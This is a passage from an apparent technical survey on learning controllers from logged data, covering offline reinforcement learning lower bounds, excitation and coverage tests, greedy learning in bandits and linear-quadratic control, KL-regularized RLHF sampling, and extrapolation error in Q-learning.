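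With 10 features and 20 steps, the construction has five ordinary states and one special state at each step, 120 states in all, and two actions. The log covers the ordinary states and both actions evenly but contains no transitions that start from a special state. The feature vector of a special state is the sum of five ordinary ones divided by $\sqrt5$. Because values are linear in the features, its value is $\sqrt5$ times that of an ordinary state under the first action. That action leads from each ordinary state to the special state of the next step and gives no reward, so the value grows by a factor of $\sqrt5$ with every step back from the end.

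The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step, where the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1. These rewards average either exactly zero or $5^{-10}$, about one ten-millionth. A policy that starts in the first special state has value 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Telling the cases apart requires detecting the bias in the final rewards, which takes on the order of $5^{20}$ samples, or about 95 trillion.

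This seems to conflict with the theory of history stacks, where enough independent regressors guarantee convergence. The difference is that value learning requires the operator to test the regressors of the Bellman equation, not the features. In this example the regressors also have full rank, since without noise the learner could calculate the values backwards from the last step. But their smallest eigenvalue is tiny. If all the weights on the first action change in the growing pattern of the true values, the equations of the first 19 steps still hold and only the last one changes, by a ten-millionth. A test on the features alone does not detect this and gives the best possible result.

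The theorem applies to a fixed log, but a deployed agent can also collect new data. In this example, the agent could resolve the uncertainty with a single exploratory run from the first special state, where the first reward would be either about 0.55 or 0. Without that run, it would need some 95 trillion more records. A greedy agent might never make the run, however. To extend their result to choosing policies, Wang, Foster and Kakade add a safe action at the start that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. An agent that estimates the unknown branch's value at less than 0.5 takes the safe action every time, even if the branch's true value is 1.

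Two kinds of added assumption restore the guarantee. One limits how far the policy may depart from the data. If, at each step $h$, the feature matrix of the states and actions the target policy would meet next is at most $C_h$ times that of the log, Wang, Foster and Kakade show that the squared error of a least-squares method has a bound proportional to $C_1C_2\cdots C_H$. Over 20 steps, this product is about 2.7 if every $C_h$ is 1.05, and about 3,300 if every $C_h$ is 1.5. The bound is therefore much smaller for an agent that changes its policy slightly and collects new data than for one that jumps to a very different policy.

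The other assumption is Bellman completeness. Write $\mathcal F$ for the class of candidate value functions and $\mathcal T f$ for the result of one exact Bellman update, which replaces $f(s,a)$ by the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action under $f$. Completeness requires

$$\mathcal T f\in\mathcal F\qquad\text{for every }f\in\mathcal F$$

so that every intermediate target of the learning process, and not just the final answer, belongs to the class. With this assumption, feature coverage is enough for least-squares evaluation, where the update uses the target policy's action instead of the best one. Linear plants with quadratic costs satisfy completeness, because an update turns one quadratic function into another. This is why so few varied records could do so much on the scalar plant. The condition is fragile elsewhere. As Foster and colleagues point out, adding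 a single function to a complete class can break it, so replacing a small network with a larger one may remove the guarantee.

Even the much stronger coverage condition, concentrability over all policies, does not make completeness unnecessary. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster and colleagues proved it. They construct a family of problems with two actions, $C_{\text{conc}}$ at most 16, and a class of two value functions that contains the values of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. A system with 50 sensors at ten levels each has $10^{50}$ states, and the cube root of that is about $5\times10^{16}$.

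Choosing between two candidate value functions would be easy in ordinary regression, because the learner could check which one better predicts the recorded answers. A log of transitions contains rewards and next states instead of those answers, so the learner has to judge each candidate partly by that candidate's own estimate of the next state's value. In Foster and colleagues' proof, the log also includes states that no policy can reach. These records create false correlations with the reachable states, which the learner can't separate when there are many states. More varied data can therefore hurt learning, an effect the researchers call over-coverage.

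Records from a real plant come from policies that ran there, so they can't include unreachable states. A second theorem covers such records, but its bound is weaker. The required number of samples grows as the smallest of three quantities, roughly the cube root of the number of states, $2^{C/32}$ and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, where $C$ is the allowed concentrability. At $C=64$, the smallest value the theorem permits, $2^{C/32}$ is only 4. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee but gives little reason to expect failure from a log with good coverage and moderate $C$.

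Later work has narrowed the gap between what has been shown possible and what has been shown impossible. *A Tutorial* (2025) lists a positive result by Tkachuk and co-authors, who still assume concentrability and a value class that contains the values of every policy. They also assume that the values are linear in known features, and their learner receives whole trajectories, whereas Foster and colleagues' learner receives separate transitions. The result is a practical reason to archive logs in their original order, even if the controller uses only a small set of selected records.

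*A Tutorial* credits Golowich and Moitra with showing in 2024 that when a log covers only a good policy, completeness is enough if the value functions are linear. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that completeness is not enough for general function classes, even if the class contains the optimal values, so a designer who uses a neural network can't rely on the linear theorem. The paper also surveys ways to recover a guarantee. One requires a second class of functions that can represent how often a good policy visits each state relative to how often the state appears in the log, as well as a clear margin between the best action and the next best.

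### Reading a log before trusting it

| Condition | Requirement | Can an operator check it on the log? | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of excitation | Every window excites all directions | No, it concerns future windows | Exponential convergence without stored data |
| Finite excitation | One window excites all directions | Yes | Convergence for a learner that stores that window |
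| Full rank | $\operatorname{rank}[X_-;U_-]=n+m$ | Yes | The exact linear plant, if there is no noise |
| Smallest eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\min}(\Omega)\ge\lambda_0$ | Yes | A learning rate, and error variance of at most $\sigma^2/\lambda_0$ |
| Lai–Wei growth | $\log\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}\to0$ | Only the trend so far | Eventual convergence under random noise, with probing that fades |
| Informativity for stabilization | $X_-$ spans the state space and some $X_+X_-^{\dagger}$ is stable | Yes | A stabilizing controller without identifying the plant |
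| Image condition | Recorded pairs can reproduce the reference model | Yes | Imitation of the reference model, exact without noise |
| Feature coverage | $\lambda_{\min}(\mathbb E_\mu[\phi\phi^{\top}])\ge\lambda_0$ | Yes | Policy evaluation, if the class is complete |
| All-policy concentrability | $\nu/\mu\le C$ for every policy | No, it depends on untried policies | A near-optimal policy, if the class is complete |
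| Single-policy concentrability | $\nu/\mu\le C$ for one good policy | No | A policy about as good as that one, under further assumptions |

An operator with a finite log can use rank, eigenvalue and coverage to check different things. Rank shows whether the log can determine the unknowns. Some settings never changed in Luo and colleagues' old log, so it could not determine their effects. In such cases, engineers can leave those settings alone, supply their effects from physical knowledge or look for other records.

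The smaller the smallest eigenvalue, the more noise in the log can distort the estimates. If an old controller set one variable according to another, as on Lazic and colleagues' server floor, small deviations from that rule can give the matrix full rank but leave the eigenvalue close to zero. Since the eigenvalue changes with the units, the operator should first put the variables on comparable scales, then compare $\sigma/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ with the size of the effects that matter for control. For value learning, the operator should test the matrix built from the regressors of the Bellman equation.

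Coverage shows for which policies the estimates can be trusted. An operator cannot compute concentrability exactly, but can count how often the log contains the proposed action in similar states, or compute $\bar\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\bar\phi$ over the recorded states with the new policy's actions. Both figures change whenever the policy is revised, as do the regressors of the Bellman equation, so a log that covered the last policy well enough may not cover the next. Neither calculation tests completeness, which the designer has to justify from knowledge of the plant.

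## When does ordinary operation supply enough variation by itself?

Tests of rank, eigenvalues and coverage apply to a log that already exists. A greedy agent produces its log as it acts, and its early estimates determine which actions it takes and records. In some systems it can learn well without exploratory actions, but in others a few unlucky early outcomes can permanently stop it from learning.

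### One unlucky reward

Suppose an agent chooses between two settings, and its choice doesn't affect the situation it meets next (a bandit problem). The old setting always gives a reward of 0.5. The new one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.9. The agent tries the new setting once, then always picks the setting with the higher average so far, staying with the new one in a tie.

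If the first trial gives 0, the new setting's average is 0 and the agent goes back to the old setting. The old setting keeps giving 0.5, so the comparison never changes. A run of failures after a good start can have the same effect. Counting both cases, the chance that the agent abandons the better setting is one in nine.

Regret, the usual measure of this kind of loss, is the total reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. Here the agent loses 0.4 per step in one case out of nine, so its expected regret after $T$ steps is about $0.044\,T$. When regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss per step does not approach zero. If an agent learns successfully, its regret grows more slowly, for example as $\sqrt T$ or $\log T$.

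Replaying the one bad record can't help, but a longer log can. If an earlier controller had logged ten trials of the new setting, the agent would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of ever abandoning that setting.

### Models that confirm themselves

Control engineers call the greedy approach certainty equivalence. The agent fits a model to its records and applies the controller that would be best if the model were right. In 1982, Lai and Robbins studied this rule on a simple task where the output is a straight-line function of the input plus noise, and the agent's goal is to bring the output to a target. They showed that when the input is restricted to a range, the agent can have a positive probability of getting stuck at the wrong end of that range.

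In an invented example, the input must lie between 1 and 3, the output equals the input plus noise, and the target output is 2. The agent first tries an input of 2.9, and noise raises the output to 3.5. It then tries 3 and gets 3. The line through the two points slopes steeply downwards, so the agent calculates that it needs an input of 3.2 to reach the target, and applies the largest input allowed, which is 3. All its later records come from that input. They give an accurate average output at 3, but the estimated slope still depends on the noisy first trial, so the agent keeps applying 3 and the average output stays one unit above the target.

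An agent can arrive at the best controller even when its parameter estimates are wrong. Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985) analysed a gradient-type learning rule for a controller that minimises output variance, with no penalty on the input. They found that the parameter estimates generally converge to a random multiple of the true parameters. For a plant $x'=ax+bu$ with noise, the best controller for this task is $u=-(a/b)x$. If both estimates are half the true values, their ratio is still correct, so the agent still uses the best controller.

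Penalizing the input removes this protection, because the best controller then depends on more than the ratio. On the scalar plant $x'=1.2x+u$ with cost $x^2+u^2$, one false model fitted the whole log and made the suboptimal controller $u=-0.7x$ look optimal. The same can happen with a worse controller. An agent that believes the plant is $x'=0.846x+0.291u$ will keep using $u=-0.5x$ indefinitely, because that controller is optimal under the false model and produces data that fit it. If random disturbances of variance $w$ act on the plant, the controller's average cost is $2.451w$ per step, about 26 per cent more than that of the best one.

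Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show that whether greedy learning works depends on false models of this kind. They consider bandit problems in which the agent knows a finite list of possible reward models. If the list contains a model that gives an inferior action its true average reward but makes it the best action, a greedy agent can settle on that action, and its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$. If the list contains no such model, the greedy agent succeeds. In the two-setting example, a false model that values the new setting at 0.3 could keep the agent on the old one. If the engineer knew from physics that the new setting must be better, no such model would remain on the list.

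### Varied contexts

In many problems, called contextual bandits, the best action depends on circumstances that the agent can see but doesn't control, such as the weather or the patient a doctor is treating. Variation in these circumstances can lead a greedy agent to use every action without deliberately exploring.

In a simple example, a single feature $x$, such as the outdoor temperature relative to its average, is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each of two settings has a reward equal to an unknown slope times $x$, plus noise. If the agent's estimated slope is larger for the first setting, it picks that setting on warm days and the other on cool days. If the estimate is larger for the second setting, it does the reverse. Either way, it uses each setting on half of the days, and the sum of $x^2$ over each setting's records grows by 1/6 per day on average. After 600 days, the standard error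 of each slope is about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, however bad the first estimates were.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give a general condition for this effect, which they call covariate diversity. For a vector of features $x$, it requires a constant $\lambda_0>0$ such that

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb E\left[x\,x^{\top}\,\mathbf 1\{x^{\top}v\ge0\}\right]\right)\ge\lambda_0\qquad\text{for every vector }v\ne0$$

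The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If $v$ is the difference between the agent's two estimated weight vectors, the indicator selects the contexts in which the agent would choose the first action. The condition therefore requires those contexts to cover every direction in the feature space, whatever the agent's current estimates are.

Under this condition and some standard assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that greedy learning with two actions has regret of order $\log T$, the best possible rate. After $t$ steps the estimates are off by roughly $1/\sqrt t$, so the agent chooses wrongly only in contexts where the two actions are almost equally good. Such contexts occur with probability about $1/\sqrt t$, and each mistake reduces the reward by about $1/\sqrt t$. The expected loss per step is therefore about $1/t$, which adds up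 to order $\log T$ over $T$ steps.

The condition fails if the reward of the second setting also has an unknown constant part. The feature vector then contains a 1, so a $v$ with −1 in that place and zeros elsewhere makes the indicator zero in every context. Suppose bad early results put the estimate of the constant at −5. With moderate slopes, the second setting will then look worse at every temperature between −1 and 1, and the agent will stop using it. Engineers should worry about this case in a cooling plant, where one setting may look worse in all weather. The theorem also covers only bandits, while a cooling plant's settings affect its next state.

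*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan et al., 2018) studies contexts that an adversary chooses and that are then slightly disturbed at random. Greedy learning then has regret of about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, with a factor that grows as the disturbances get smaller. When each action has its own unknown weights, the guarantee also needs a "warm start", a modest amount of earlier data on every action. An old log could supply these data without new exploration.

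Bastani and colleagues propose the Greedy-First algorithm for cases where it is unclear whether the contexts vary enough. The agent starts by acting greedily and tracks the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of each action's recorded contexts. It keeps acting greedily as long as this eigenvalue grows in proportion to time, and otherwise switches to a standard algorithm that explores. Because it can explore when needed, Greedy-First achieves the optimal regret rate even without covariate diversity. An operator who forbids exploration loses that guarantee but can still use the eigenvalue test to detect when the data vary too little.

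### When the unknowns lie outside the plant

Ordinary operation is most informative when the agent's actions don't affect what it needs to learn. Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a building that can make ice at night, when electricity is cheap, and melt it during the day. The agent knows how the ice tank works, but not how prices and cooling demand will change. Prices and demand are exogenous inputs, meaning that they follow the same course whatever the agent does.

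Suppose electricity cost 10 cents a unit last night and 25 cents during the day, a unit of electricity makes a unit of cooling, and a fifth of the ice melts before use. Even if the agent made no ice, it can calculate that 10 units of daytime cooling from ice would have required 12.5 units of electricity at night, for 125 cents instead of 250. The agent can work out the result of every possible schedule from a single day's record, including schedules it has never tried, so a greedy agent can't get stuck through lack of data about the alternatives.

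This works because the engineer supplies the effect of the action, which was missing from Luo and colleagues' old log. If making ice changed the chiller's efficiency in an unknown way, the building would have the same problem.

### How much is lost in linear-quadratic control

In *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), Simchowitz and Foster study linear plants with quadratic costs. They prove that, when the whole plant is unknown, the lowest achievable regret (the extra cost an agent incurs because it has to learn) grows as $\sqrt{d_xd_u^2T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d_x$ and $d_u$ are the numbers of state variables and inputs and $T$ is the number of time steps. Certainty equivalence with added random noise achieves this rate if the noise fades at the right speed.

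The square root comes from balancing the loss caused by added noise against the loss caused by estimation error. Noise lets the agent learn about the direction that the feedback rule hides, and the squared error in that direction is inversely proportional to the total noise variance applied so far. If the variance at each step falls as $1/\sqrt t$, its total grows as $\sqrt t$. The noise and the remaining error then each cause a loss proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ per step, which adds up to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. Reducing the noise would increase the loss from error, while adding more would increase the loss from the noise itself.

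Regret can grow more slowly when the agent already knows part of the system's dynamics. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) shows that it can grow only as a power of $\log T$ in two cases. In the first, the agent knows the effect of the input but not how the state evolves by itself. In the second, it knows how the state evolves by itself but not the effect of the input, and the optimal controller makes real use of every input. The paper also proves that if this last condition fails, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is again unavoidable.

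On the scalar plant, random disturbances keep $x$ moving, so an agent that knows the effect of $u$ learns the coefficient 1.2 from ordinary operation under any stabilizing controller. If the agent instead knows the coefficient, it can learn the effect of $u$ from the controller's actions, as long as they aren't zero.

The best controller would cost about 1.95 million $w$ over a million steps.

| Agent on the plant $x'=1.2x+u$ | Extra cost over a million steps |
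|---|---|
| Both numbers unknown, stuck at $u=-0.7x$ | $34{,}500\,w$ |
| Both numbers unknown, with the best noise that fades as $1/\sqrt t$ | $2{,}500\,w$ |
| Effect of the input known, no noise added | $35\,w$ |

These figures come from formulas for small errors and leave out the first, rough phase of learning. They show that knowing the effect of the input helps far more than any choice of noise. The fading noise and the remaining errors together account for about 0.13 per cent of the total cost. On this plant, the case against exploration would therefore have to rest on the harm a single bad action can do, not on the average cost of exploring.

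Some methods explore without adding noise to the input. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Continuous-Time Systems* (Shirani Faradonbeh and Shirani Faradonbeh, 2023) randomizes the estimated model and applies the controller that would be best for the randomized version. Its regret in continuous time is of order $\sqrt T\log T$. The method still explores, because the model it acts on deliberately differs from the agent's estimate. The paper states that accurate estimates require suboptimal actions, which is true when the whole plant is unknown but not in the two partly known cases.

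### Can a safety limit help the agent learn?

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, find that limiting the state can speed up learning for a plant with one state variable and one input. Their safety rule requires the expected next state to stay between two fixed bounds. They compare their agent with the best "truncated" linear controller, which follows $u=-Kx$ unless that would push the expected next state past a bound, in which case it applies the input that puts it exactly on that bound.

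This bend in the controller supplies the missing variation. Suppose the upper bound on the scalar plant is 1. With the gain that is optimal without the limit, 0.794, the expected next gap is $0.406x$, so the limit takes effect when the gap exceeds about 2.5. At a gap of 1, the controller applies −0.794. At a gap of 4, it applies −3.8 instead of −3.18. The limit alone changes the ratio of action to state from −0.794 to −0.95, so the two records together determine both the growth factor and the effect of the input.

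Schiffer and Janson prove that if disturbances push the plant to its limit during a constant fraction of steps, the error in the estimated parameters falls as $1/\sqrt t$, apart from logarithmic factors. Without a limit, the best schedule of fading noise reduces the error in the hidden direction only as $t^{-1/4}$. After a million steps, these rates give errors of 0.001 and about 0.03, ignoring constants.

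Faster learning doesn't lead to lower regret, however. An agent that is unsure of the plant has to keep a margin from the limit in proportion to its uncertainty. Its loss is therefore proportional to the error, whereas without the limit it would be proportional to the square of the error. A loss of $1/\sqrt t$ per step again adds up to $\sqrt T$. When the disturbances are too small to reach the limit often, the limit provides little information, and the problem is close to the ordinary one, where regret is also about $\sqrt T$. This still improves on the $T^{2/3}$ of earlier work with safety limits, and the regret is measured against a stronger class of controllers.

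The algorithm also explores for the first $\sqrt T$ steps, when it runs a known safe controller and adds a random push of $1/\log T$ in either direction. With a million steps planned, that means 1,000 steps with pushes of about 0.07. It then applies the best controller for its current estimates, adjusted for safety. The result therefore supports a short exploratory phase followed by greedy operation, on a plant whose limits affect routine operation. Schiffer and Janson leave open whether the same regret is possible for all kinds of noise in higher dimensions.

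### Policies that explore because they are random

Work on language models uses the word "greedy" for something quite different. A developer trains a model on people's comparisons of its responses, and usually also penalizes it for moving too far from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\hat r$ the estimated reward, the best policy under this penalty is

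$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,\hat r(x,a)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the response and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The policy favours responses with high estimated rewards but gives every response of the reference model some probability.

In the two-setting example, the penalty would have let the agent recover from the unlucky first trial. Suppose the reference policy picks each setting half the time and $\eta$ is 2. After that trial, the estimates are 0.5 for the old setting and 0 for the new one. The agent still chooses the new setting 27 per cent of the time, so further trials soon correct the misleading estimate. With $\eta=20$, it would choose the new setting only about once in 22,000 steps.

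*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this formally. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula can raise or lower any response's probability by at most a factor of $e^\eta$. An agent that always uses its current estimates, with no bonus for uncertainty, then has regret of order $e^\eta \log T$. In each round, it draws one response from its own policy and the other from the reference policy, so half its data come from a policy that doesn't become less varied as the agent learns.

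The $\log T$ rate is for regret measured against the best policy under the penalty, and that policy is itself random. In the two-setting example with $\eta=2$, it chooses the better setting only 69 per cent of the time and gets an average reward of 0.776, whereas always choosing the better setting would get 0.9. The difference of 0.124 per step continues for ever, but this regret doesn't include it. For a chatbot, the penalty has a purpose of its own, and varied answers may be welcome, but a cooling plant controller with the same numbers would keep using the worse setting almost a third of the time.

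In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) analyzes how much reward would be lost by using only the response that the learned reward model ranks highest. If the best response leads the others by a fixed margin in every reward model the learner considers, the total loss stays bounded however long learning continues. But the agent still collects its data with the random policy, and Kang points out that "greedy" here does not mean choosing responses deterministically. If the agent sent out only the top-ranked response and learned from nothing else, the theorem would no longer apply, and it could get stuck like the agent with two settings.

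The exponential factor reflects a limit on exploration by random sampling. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) cites a lower bound for online DPO, a common method that learns from responses its current model produces. The amount of feedback it needs is at least on the order of the smaller of two numbers. The first is $e^{\eta}$ for rewards up to 1, which is about 22,000 when $\eta$ is 10, and the second measures how much rarer good responses are under the reference model than under the optimal policy. Methods that seek out informative responses avoid this bound and need an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Random sampling is therefore an easy way to explore when good responses are already fairly common, but a poor way to find rare ones.

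*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fast rate holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL. Regret grows as a power of $\log T$, without the exponential factor, but the result requires a separate exploration policy whose responses cover every direction of the feature space. In each round, the agent draws one greedy response from its current best policy and another from the exploration policy, and regret counts only the greedy response.

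### Auto-exploration

*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) addresses full reinforcement learning problems, where actions affect later states. The agent learns from a single continuous run of its own policy and never adds random actions. Its policy starts by picking all actions with equal probability, and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions with higher estimated return. The shifts are kept small enough that, with high probability, the best action in each state never becomes too rare to try. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

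The version that stores a separate value for each state and action mainly assumes that some deterministic optimal policy would eventually visit every state. The agent then visits every state too, because it always has some chance of taking a series of optimal actions. This assumption fits a warehouse whose stock rises and falls through all levels under good management. It fits a data centre less well, because the best policy there may never let the room overheat, so the agent isn't guaranteed to learn how to respond to overheating. A second version, for linear value functions, also allows random optimal policies.

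The rate also makes the guarantee look much stronger than it is in practice. For a problem with 100 states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 1, the proof guarantees only that the probability of the best action stays above about 3 in 10 million. If the optimal policy visits all states equally often and forgets its starting point at a rate of one half per step, the constant in front of $1/\epsilon^2$ exceeds $10^{48}$. This constant is only an upper bound. In tests on simulated route planning, inventory and a classical robotics problem, Ju and Lan report that their method used 34 to 485 times fewer samples per policy evaluation than methods that first estimate how quickly the system forgets its starting point.

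Not adding random actions does little to help an operator avoid harmful trials, because the uniform starting policy still tries every action, including dangerous ones, in every state it reaches. Starting from a trusted controller would avoid this, but a deterministic controller always takes the same action in a given state, so the agent would have no variation to learn from.

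## Why can values learned from old data mislead the next policy?

An agent that learns from an earlier controller's log must estimate the value of settings the controller seldom or never used. If an estimate is too high, the greedy policy will choose that setting because of the mistake. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) called this extrapolation error and found that it can ruin a policy even when the log is large.

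### How one bad guess spreads

Suppose a plant can run its water at 18, 20 or 22 degrees, which uses 42, 40 or 60 units of energy per step, respectively. For simplicity, assume the state never changes and the discount factor is 0.9. Running at 20 degrees forever is then worth −40/0.1 = −400. The log contains many steps at 18 and 20 degrees but none at 22. The agent assumes that value changes linearly with temperature, so it estimates the value of 22 degrees by extending the line through its values for 18 and 20.

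| | 18 degrees | 20 degrees | 22 degrees (never logged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −402 | −400 | −420 |
| First estimate | −402 | −400 | −398 |
| After one round of Q-learning updates | −400.2 | −398.2 | −396.2 |
| After many rounds | −384 | −382 | −380 |

The first estimates are correct for both logged settings. But the update for 20 degrees uses the highest value at the next step, now the guess of −398 for 22 degrees, so the target becomes −40 − 0.9 × 398 = −398.2. This raises the line and the guess with it, and the next round repeats the error. The estimates for the two logged settings end up 18 units too high, despite plenty of data, and the estimate for 22 degrees ends up 40 too high. The greedy policy runs at 22 degrees and uses 50% more energy. The Bellman error on every record is zero, so a check against the log would not reveal the problem.

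Taking the maximum makes overestimates more harmful than underestimates. If the agent had estimated the value of 22 degrees at −430, that estimate would not have affected the maximum. Errors therefore push values up even when they are high and low equally often. For example, if three settings are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate is on average about 8.5 too high.

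The error that Fujimoto and colleagues describe has other sources besides missing actions. When a plant responds randomly to actions, a few records give a distorted estimate of which states follow an action. Replay also usually draws records uniformly, so the network fits best the situations that were common under the old policy, which may be rare under the new one.

A deployed agent would correct this overestimate once it ran at 22 degrees. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors may even help an acting agent by leading it to try settings it knows little about. Even under a ban on exploratory actions, then, an agent can still try new settings when it wrongly rates them best, and the greedy rule doesn't limit how far those settings are from past practice.

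### Learning from another agent's experience

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates $Q$ and another learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. The learner never collected data of its own. It received one of three datasets:

- the million transitions another agent had produced during training, with large random noise added to its actions;
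- the same stream of transitions as an agent that was acting and learning at the same time;
- a million transitions from a trained expert.

The passive learner did much worse than the agent that supplied the data in all three cases. In the shared-stream case, both agents used the same algorithm and records, yet their performance differed greatly in every trial. With the expert's data, the learner soon preferred actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit.

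In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) extended the shared-stream experiment, which they called tandem learning, to 57 Atari games. The passive agent again generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agent learned from. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy choices differed in more than 75 per cent of states on average.

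To find the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active agent's targets. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Computing targets from a network's own estimates therefore makes the problem worse but is not its root cause. The three-setting plant shows why, because the straight line ranks 22 degrees first even with correct targets of −402 and −400.

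In another version of the experiment, the researchers copied a trained agent, let one copy keep playing without further learning, and trained the other on the resulting data. The learner started with a nearly optimal policy and its data came from that same policy, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. A new controller that kept learning during the "shadow mode" of a staged deployment would also be a passive learner.

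Several of their variations bear on what a stored record can do:

- Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.
- More random actions by the active agent improved the passive agent's relative performance, but randomness in the game itself made little difference. Disturbances in a plant may likewise be a poor substitute for variation in its settings.
- A passive agent that borrowed the active agent's network and trained only the last, linear layer did as well as the active agent.

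The last result suggests that the danger is smaller with fixed features, which are common in adaptive control, than with a network that learns its own features. However, the fixed features in this case came from an agent that had acted in the environment.

These experiments used algorithms that are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated them on 31 simulated tasks with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside the model. Agents that learned only from another agent's data generally did worse, though some learned faster at first and on a few tasks they did no worse. In a maze, the places on the final route of the active agent, which collected the data, appeared a median of 650 times in that data. An agent trained on the complete log took a route with a median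 of 54.5 and never reached the goal. Its policy had exploited errors in the model, which led it into unfamiliar places where the model was even less accurate.

Chen and colleagues found that expert data made the problem worse because it covered only a few ways of doing the task. Data from an agent rewarded only for exploring helped in many tasks but contained too little useful behaviour for the hardest ones. Mixing task reward with exploration reward could work better on those.

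Adding a small amount of the learner's own experience to the stored data recovered most of the lost performance. In the Atari experiments, the gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was the learner's own, and disappeared when half was. Chen and colleagues generally recovered the active agent's performance with 10 per cent. When they let the learner collect data only if its model's error on its own test runs was more than 1.35 times the error on the stored data, it needed an average of 5.67 per cent.

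This is encouraging for a deployed agent, whose log fills with its own actions, but it doesn't show that greedy data are enough. The added experience was not purely greedy, because DreamerV3 samples its actions and the standard Atari agent takes some random ones. The 5.67 per cent also excludes the test runs, which took four episodes for every 5,000 steps of training. On a real plant, an untested policy would be in control during those episodes too.

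### When the updates themselves diverge

The three-setting estimates were wrong but converged. With other features, Q-learning can make the weights grow without bound. Van Hasselt and colleagues' earlier example diverged because the log contained states in the wrong proportions. Having actions in the wrong proportions can also cause divergence.

Suppose a plant has one state, an old action with estimated value $w$ and a new one with estimated value $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. The log contains only the old action, and $w$ starts slightly above zero. The target for the old action uses the higher estimate, $2w$, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is $0.9\times2w=1.8w$. This is higher than $w$, so each update raises both $w$ and the next target. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ grows by 8 per cent per update, or about 2,200-fold in 100 updates.

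Updates from records of the new action reduce $w$, because the estimate for that action, $2w$, is above the target. If these records make up a share $p$ of the log, the average update is proportional to $(0.8-1.2p)\,w$, so $w$ shrinks only if $p$ is above two thirds. An even split between the actions would be good data for comparing them, but it still makes the estimate diverge.

Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, reviews a general condition that prevents this. Let $a$ be the logged action, $a^*$ the greedy action in the same state, and $\mu$ the distribution of the log. The condition can be written as

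$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_\mu\left[\phi(s,a^*)\phi(s,a^*)^{\top}\right]\prec\mathbb E_\mu\left[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^{\top}\right]$$

and it must hold whatever the current weights are. In every feature direction, the logged actions must carry more weight than the discounted greedy ones. In the example this means $3.24<1+3p$, or a share of about 75 per cent for the new action. That is stricter than the two thirds actually required, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

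As Kara points out, the condition suggests that the behaviour policy should stay close to the greedy one. This conflicts with the need for records of other actions. A deployed greedy agent moves towards the condition as it acts, but slowly if it replays its whole history uniformly. In the example, after a year of the old action, the agent would need two years of the new one. Replaying recent records more often would shorten this, but the agent would then use the varied old records less.

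The conflict disappears in some special cases. Q-learning converges if it keeps a separate value for each cell of a grid of states and actions and the process visits the cells regularly enough. It also converges if rewards and transitions are exactly linear in the features, which makes the value class complete. Kara shows that both results extend to systems whose recorded state omits part of what determines the future, such as a building with no sensor for the heat stored in its walls. In the two-action example, only the repeated updates diverge, and solving the equations directly would give $w=0$.

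### Staying within the record

Extrapolation can do no harm if the agent never uses the values it had to guess. Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the maximum in Q-learning to actions that the log contains for the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal B}Q(s',a')\right]$$

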